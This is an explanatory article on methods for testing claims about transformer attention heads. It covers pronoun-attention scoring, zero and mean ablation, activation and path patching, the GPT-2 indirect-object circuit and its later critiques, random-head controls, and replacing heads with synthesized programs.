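Suppose a model reads "Anna gave Tom the keys because he was driving. The driver was" and continues with "Tom". In one head's attention map, the row for "he" has a bright cell in the column for "Tom". A researcher might caption the map as showing that this head links a pronoun to its noun and that the model's answer depends on the link. That caption makes separate claims about where the head attends, what it writes, and whether the model's output depends on the head.

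| Claim | Evidence for it | A result that counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The head attends from a pronoun to its noun | A high score on texts that played no part in choosing the head | Equal attention to the other nouns |
| It writes which noun that is | A head output that changes with the noun and that later layers can use | The same effect whether the noun is "Tom" or "Sam" |
| The answer depends on it | A larger change in the answer than from altering other heads | An equally large change from random heads in the same layers |

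### Scoring the pattern

For a pronoun at position p whose noun is at position c, one can compute

score = A[p,c] − the average of A[p,s] over the other nouns s

and average it over many pronouns. Subtracting the other nouns matters. A head that gives 0.30 to the right noun and 0.28 to each of two others scores only 0.02, because it attends to nouns in general. The researcher should pick the head on one set of texts and report its score on another, since the top scorer among a thousand heads owes part of its score to luck.

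Held-out texts of the same kind can share a flaw with the original texts. In the example, "Tom" is both the right noun and the most recent name. "Tom gave Anna the keys because he was driving" separates these explanations, because "Anna" is now the most recent name. In "Anna gave Tom the keys because it was raining", the pronoun refers to nobody, so strong attention to "Tom" would suggest that the head attends from any pronoun to a name. The 185 sentences about cities and countries served the same purpose for the place-name head. The causal mask also limits the claim, because no head can attend from "he" to "Tom" in "When he arrived, Tom sat down".

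Another check is to keep the pronoun and the names in place and shuffle the words around them. If the score doesn't drop, the head probably relies on position or word type rather than on the meaning of the sentence. A drop is harder to interpret, because shuffled text is unlike the training data and may disrupt the earlier layers that the head depends on.

### Reading what the head writes

To see what a head would write if it attended only to "Tom", a researcher can multiply the residual stream at "Tom" by W_O W_V and convert the result into a score for each token in the vocabulary. If "Tom" scores near the top, the head copies names.

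This works best for heads near the output. Ahmad and colleagues note that such direct readings become less reliable in earlier layers. The pronoun head is a difficult case because it writes at the position of "he", and later heads have to carry the information to the end of the text. Its output could identify Tom with a vector very different from the one for the word "Tom".

### Zero and mean ablation

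Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero to show how far the lead of "Tom" over "Anna" falls without the head. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference texts. Later layers may rely on that average as a constant, which zero ablation also removes.

A programming mistake can spoil both methods. Software usually joins the vectors r[t] of all the heads and multiplies the result by one output matrix. Setting a block of numbers to zero after that multiplication removes a slice of every head's contribution instead of the whole contribution of one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the correct and mistaken versions on a copying task. The head effects measured with the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

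Even correct ablations can differ in strength. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, a strength of 0 removes a signal and −1 reverses it. Suppose a component's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. The neutral value is the midpoint, 2, so setting the activation to zero has a strength of −2, well past a reversal. If the activations were 1 and −1, the midpoint would be zero, and zero ablation would remove the signal exactly. Zero ablation can therefore be mild on one prompt and extreme on another.

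A small effect from removing a head does not prove that the head is irrelevant, because backup heads may compensate, and a large effect may reflect general damage to the model. In the copying study, removing any of five heads did more harm on held-out examples than removing random heads. But the harm was not clearly specific to copying. Removing random heads produced as large a gap between the harm to copying and the harm to arithmetic about 8% of the time, and 27% of the time in a rerun.

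### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a related prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it over ablation in most situations. For the pronoun head, one can change "he" to "she", which makes "Anna" the right answer. The researcher runs the model on the changed prompt and saves the head's output at the pronoun. The next step is to run the original prompt, insert the saved output at the same position and let the later layers respond. If the lead of "Tom" is 3 logits on the original prompt, −3 on the changed one and 1.8 after patching, the patch has produced

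(3 − 1.8) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.2

or 20% of the effect of changing the pronoun.

The choice of changed prompt determines what the experiment tests. Changing the pronoun tests where the head attends. The names come before the pronoun, so under the causal mask they have the same keys and values in both prompts. The head's output can differ only because its attention weights differ, or because it attends to the pronoun itself. Changing "Tom" to "Sam" tests the content that the head passes on. The attention map should stay much the same, and the patch should raise the score of "Sam". If the score does not rise, the head may pass on only a gender or a position. Neither pair of prompts will reveal the heads that detect that a name should come next, because those heads do the same thing in both prompts of each pair.

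The direction of patching also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda use "noising" for inserting activations from the changed prompt into the original run, and "denoising" for the reverse. Noising tests whether a head is necessary for the answer, and denoising tests whether restoring it is enough. With two heads, the results depend on how their effects combine.

| | Noise one head | Denoise one head |
| --- | --- | --- |
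| The answer needs both heads | The answer breaks | The answer stays broken |
| Either head is enough | The answer survives | The answer returns |

A researcher will miss heads that others can replace if they use only noising, and heads that work only in combination with others if they use only denoising.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the result as a difference in logits. Between two candidates, adding 2 logits can raise a probability from 27% to 73% or from 98.2% to 99.8%, so changes in probability exaggerate the effects of some heads and hide those of others. But if a patch damages the model until it has no preference, the logit difference on the changed prompt goes from −3 to 0, which looks like restoring half the effect. Checking each name's logit separately would expose this.

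Two papers from 2026 apply patching to pronouns. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* shows attention maps of "Pronoun Selection" heads in small Qwen3 models and GPT-2, and also patches the heads to test whether the probability of a plural pronoun falls. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* uses two sets of changed prompts, one to find heads that carry the pronoun belonging to a particular occupation and one to find heads that copy the latest pronoun. Zeroing 11 of the heads found this way cut accuracy to 0.16 in two OLMo models, and zeroing 29 cut it to 0.30 in a Qwen model. Drops this large show that the models depend on something in those heads, but ruling out general damage requires a comparison with zeroing other heads.

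### Freezing the attention pattern

A patched head output can differ from the original in its attention weights, its value vectors or both. To separate these effects, a researcher can save the head's attention pattern from the original prompt and make the head use it on the changed prompt. The head then still attends to "Tom", even though the text now says "she". If the model still answers "Tom", the pattern matters. If it switches to "Anna", other parts of the model are enough to find the right person.

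One can also replace the pattern with even attention and leave the value vectors unchanged, as in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026). Rivière and Trott instead set W_Q and W_K to zero, which makes all the scores equal if the head has no bias terms. They also tried resetting both matrices to their weights at the first training step, and used a less relevant head from the same layer for comparison.

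Forcing a head to attend uniformly can add new content to the residual stream. An idle head that normally attends to a sink would instead write an average of the text so far, and the damage may come from that addition.

Researchers sometimes freeze the patterns of other heads so that an intervention cannot change where those heads attend. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes ablating attention at the last token in one layer while keeping the patterns in all other layers fixed. The result is easier to interpret, but the method will miss any component whose main function is to change where later heads attend.

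### Following one path

Ordinary patching lets everything downstream respond, so it cannot distinguish a head that affects the answer through a particular later head from one that acts by another route. Path patching can. For the path from the pronoun head to a later head's query, the researcher

- saves the activations from the original and the changed prompt,
- runs the original prompt with the pronoun head's changed output, holds all other heads at their saved outputs, and records the query that the later head would compute,
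- runs the original prompt again with only that query replaced, and measures the answer.

The pronoun head writes its output at "he", but the model predicts "Tom" from the last position, so the head cannot have a direct path to the answer. A test of direct effects alone would score it zero, however important it was.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 Small, is the best-known work that combines attention maps with interventions. In one example, the text first mentions Mary and John going shopping together and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average lead was 3.56 logits. The researchers made the changed prompts by filling the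 same sentence templates with three unrelated names.

"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output. Path patching from each head to the final scores showed that only a few heads, including the name movers, had a large direct effect on those scores. The paper then tested each part of the claim about those heads.

| Claim about the name movers | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
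| They attend to the right name | Average attention from the last position | 0.59 |
| They write the name they attend to | Share of names that the value-output circuit puts among its top five tokens | Over 95%, against under 20% for an average head |
| The answer depends on them | Path patching to the final scores | A large drop in the lead |

Attention maps alone would not have distinguished the name movers from two negative name movers, one of them the copy-suppression head in layer 10, because they all attend to names in the same way. Only the value-output circuit and the interventions showed the difference.

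The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Path patching to the name movers' queries pointed to four earlier heads that attend from the last position to the second "John". When the researchers patched that path, the name movers attended more to "John", so the researchers called the four earlier heads S-inhibition heads (S for subject). These heads affect the answer by changing where the name movers attend, so freezing the name movers' patterns would hide this effect. Tracing further back, the researchers found heads that detect the repeated name, and they also checked these heads on random tokens. The full circuit has 26 heads.

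To test the whole account, Wang and colleagues kept these heads at the positions where each should act and mean-ablated the rest. The circuit retained 87% of the lead. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence that mentioned "Mary" raised the share of wrong preferences from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the share was 0.4%.

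They also found gaps in their own account. When they searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found some for which the two leads differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original lead. The account also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which the model needs to do the task.

### Later criticism of the circuit

The 87% depends partly on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. The score fell when they ablated at every token position and rose when they ablated the connections between components instead of whole components. The median was well over 100% when they ablated connections at the positions specified by the circuit.

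The averaging method also changed the score. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the full model's gives 70%, but averaging the percentages for each prompt, 50% and 150%, gives 100%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between individual prompts, so a good average partly reflects scores above 100% cancelling scores below it.

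Mean ablation over sentences with other names preserves the information that a name should come next, while zero ablation removes it. The two methods therefore test circuits for different tasks, so a faithfulness score is incomplete unless the ablation method is reported with it.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looks for the smallest set of heads in GPT-2 Small that is sufficient for the task, using its own test with a threshold of 0.9. Together, three of the four S-inhibition heads pass. No single head in the model scores above 0.073 and no pair scores above 0.466, so testing heads one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered much. In five copies of the model trained from other random seeds, two or three heads were enough at a threshold of 0.95.

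How well the circuit works on other sentences is less clear. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports how circuits that an automatic method found on one form of the task scored on other forms. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored −0.62 on sentences with three. But it scored only 0.07 on sentences with two, so the method had not found a good circuit to begin with, and we can learn little about the 26 heads from these scores.

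Researchers now check new methods against those heads. *Beyond Patching* (2026), for example, ranks all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and measures how high the 26 rank. Miller and colleagues warned against this use because a method that uses a different ablation may find different heads without being wrong.

### Random heads as a control

Removing any head may do some harm, so a claim about one head or group needs a comparison with randomly chosen heads. Because layers differ in how much they affect the output, the random set should have the same number of heads from each layer as the set being tested. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used this control in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* and tested the heads on a different task from the one used to choose them. They chose eight heads in Pythia-410M using prompts made of repeated letters, then removed them while the model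 judged which of two states was supported by more written reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets from the same layers.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) shows why one random sample may not be enough. Xu's method first ranks heads by how many directions their outputs span during training, which indicates whether they respond to content. It then screens all heads for a pattern such as induction, and separately removes the selected group, a random group from the same layers, and every head in those layers. In a model with 51 million parameters, removing four selected heads cut accuracy at recalling a code word from 84% to 15%. Removing four other heads from the same layer left it at 85%. Removing only one of the selected heads left it at 59.6% or higher.

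The results for Pythia 1B were less tidy. It completed only 4.05% of the induction sequences correctly, and removing its 11 most clearly induction-like heads reduced this to zero. Xu then removed random heads from the same layers.

| Accuracy after removing random heads | No heads removed | First sample | Mean of eight more | Range of the eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
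| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

Xu could not find a consistent mechanism behind the increases and attributes them to variation between samples. A researcher who saw only the first sample in Pythia 1B might conclude that the other heads in these layers suppress induction, while one who saw only the sample with 0.65% might conclude that they are nearly as important for induction as the selected heads.

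Xu recommends at least five samples when the effect of random removal is large or goes in an unexpected direction, and considers one adequate otherwise. That seems too lenient, because one result close to the original accuracy gives no idea of the spread. Five samples are also too few for a conventional significance test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the formula

p = (1 + number of controls that do at least as well) / (1 + number of controls)

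where p is a small number if controls rarely match the claimed result. If the selected heads beat all five random groups, p is still 1/6, or 0.17. It takes 19 groups to reach 0.05. For a single head in a layer of 32, only 31 other heads are available, so p cannot fall below 0.03.

Testing several claims at once requires more random sets of heads. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) used 20 random sets for each of 12 settings in a model for images and text. With 20 sets, the smallest possible p was 0.048. After correction for 12 settings, the first result needed a p of about 0.004 to pass, which would take 239 sets per setting. The study also used random heads matched by how much they attend to the image. For the pronoun head, a similar control would be heads that attend equally strongly to some other earlier noun.

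### Untrained models and searches over many heads

An untrained model with the same design shows which patterns need no learning. One can run the pronoun score on several copies with random weights and compare the best head in each with the best head in the trained model. The need for this comparison is clearest for elaborate methods. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that an automatic measure of feature interpretability gave similar scores for trained Pythia models and versions with randomised weights. If the trained head does score higher than the untrained ones, this shows only that its score reflects training, which is not enough to establish a claim about pronouns.

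Comparing the best head with the best head in a control, rather than with an average one, also corrects for having searched many heads. The same correction works with shuffled labels. For the pronoun score, a researcher would randomly reassign which noun counts as correct in each text, score every head and record the highest score. Repeating this many times shows how high the best score gets by luck. The real best score should exceed 95% of these recorded scores. Testing each head separately and correcting for 1,024 tests would instead require a p-value of about 0.00005, which takes more than 20,000 shuffles.

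*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) applies this test to the 784 heads of a Qwen model. Twelve heads separated two classes with an AUC above 0.821, the threshold set by the shuffled maxima, and the best head scored 0.840. That head failed a second test, which required each head to score two standard deviations above its own shuffled average. Its shuffled scores varied so widely that it needed 0.924 to pass. The researchers recommend dropping the second test.

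A head can have a real effect that is irrelevant to the claim being tested, and correcting for multiple tests won't remove it. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) measured how 1,600 heads influenced a model's choice between lettered options, then repeated the measurement at points in the text where the model had nothing to decide. Even after a standard correction for multiple tests, 591 heads were still flagged there. Some heads sharpen or flatten the letters' scores everywhere, so the researchers subtracted this baseline from each head's effect. The ten highest-ranked heads kept their places.

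### Replacing heads with programs

If a claim about where a head attends is precise, it should be possible to write it as a program. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write one for every head in BERT, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. For each head, the language model received a summary of the strongest attention weights on simple children's stories and wrote a Python function that predicts the head's attention map from the text alone. After one round of corrections, this produced 1,664 programs and cost about $150.

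They scored each program's map P against the real one:

overlap = Σ min(A[t,s], P[t,s]) / Σ max(A[t,s], P[t,s]), with the sums over all t and s

For each head, they then took the best match among the programs for all the heads in the model. The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, though an appendix gives 61% and 67% for the first two. The best match was nearly always a program written for a different head.

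These averages are less impressive for heads with a sink. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to the noun that a pronoun refers to. A program that always attends to the first token scores 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%, even though it gives the noun no attention.

Hayes and colleagues used overlap only as a filter. They also put the programs' attention maps into the running models in place of the real ones, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. When the programs came from the wrong category, replacing only 5% to 10% of the heads raised perplexity by more than 1,000%.

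Comparing replacement with deletion of the same heads is more informative. In TinyLlama, the two had the same effect on perplexity until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. On question-answering tests, their effects were almost indistinguishable up to about half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues infer that the first heads replaced or deleted are mostly attention sinks. Replacing these heads successfully proves little, because the model does equally well without them. The heavy damage done by the wrong programs doesn't strengthen the evidence, because it may come from making idle heads write something.

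The evidence for the programs is stronger where they outperform deletion. They did so on perplexity in GPT-2 and Llama-3B at every level tested. But the replacement keeps each head's value and output matrices, so it tests only whether a program describes where the head attends, not what the head writes.

### What a published attention figure should state

To judge an attention figure, a reader needs information that is not in the picture. The examples below are for an invented figure of the pronoun head.

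| Item | What to state | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads shown | Model, layer, head number and text, and whether the software added a first marker | Layer 12, head 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, on one prompt with the marker |
| How they were chosen | The score, the number of heads searched and the result on held-out texts | Highest pronoun score of 1,024 heads on 500 texts; 0.41 on 500 others |
| Pooling rule | How and in what order the figure merges heads, layers and positions | None |
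| First token | Whether the figure includes its column, and whether the rows were rescaled without it | Column included, rows not rescaled |
| Colour scale | Range, linear or logarithmic, shared or separate for each head, and any cut-off | Linear from 0 to 1, no cut-off |
| Controls | The intervention, its effect, and the spread of effects for comparable heads | Mean ablation lowers the right noun's lead by 1.2 logits; the 31 other heads in the layer lower it by at most 0.4 |

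A researcher who has run no intervention should note that in the last row and limit the caption to the claim that the head attends to the noun.
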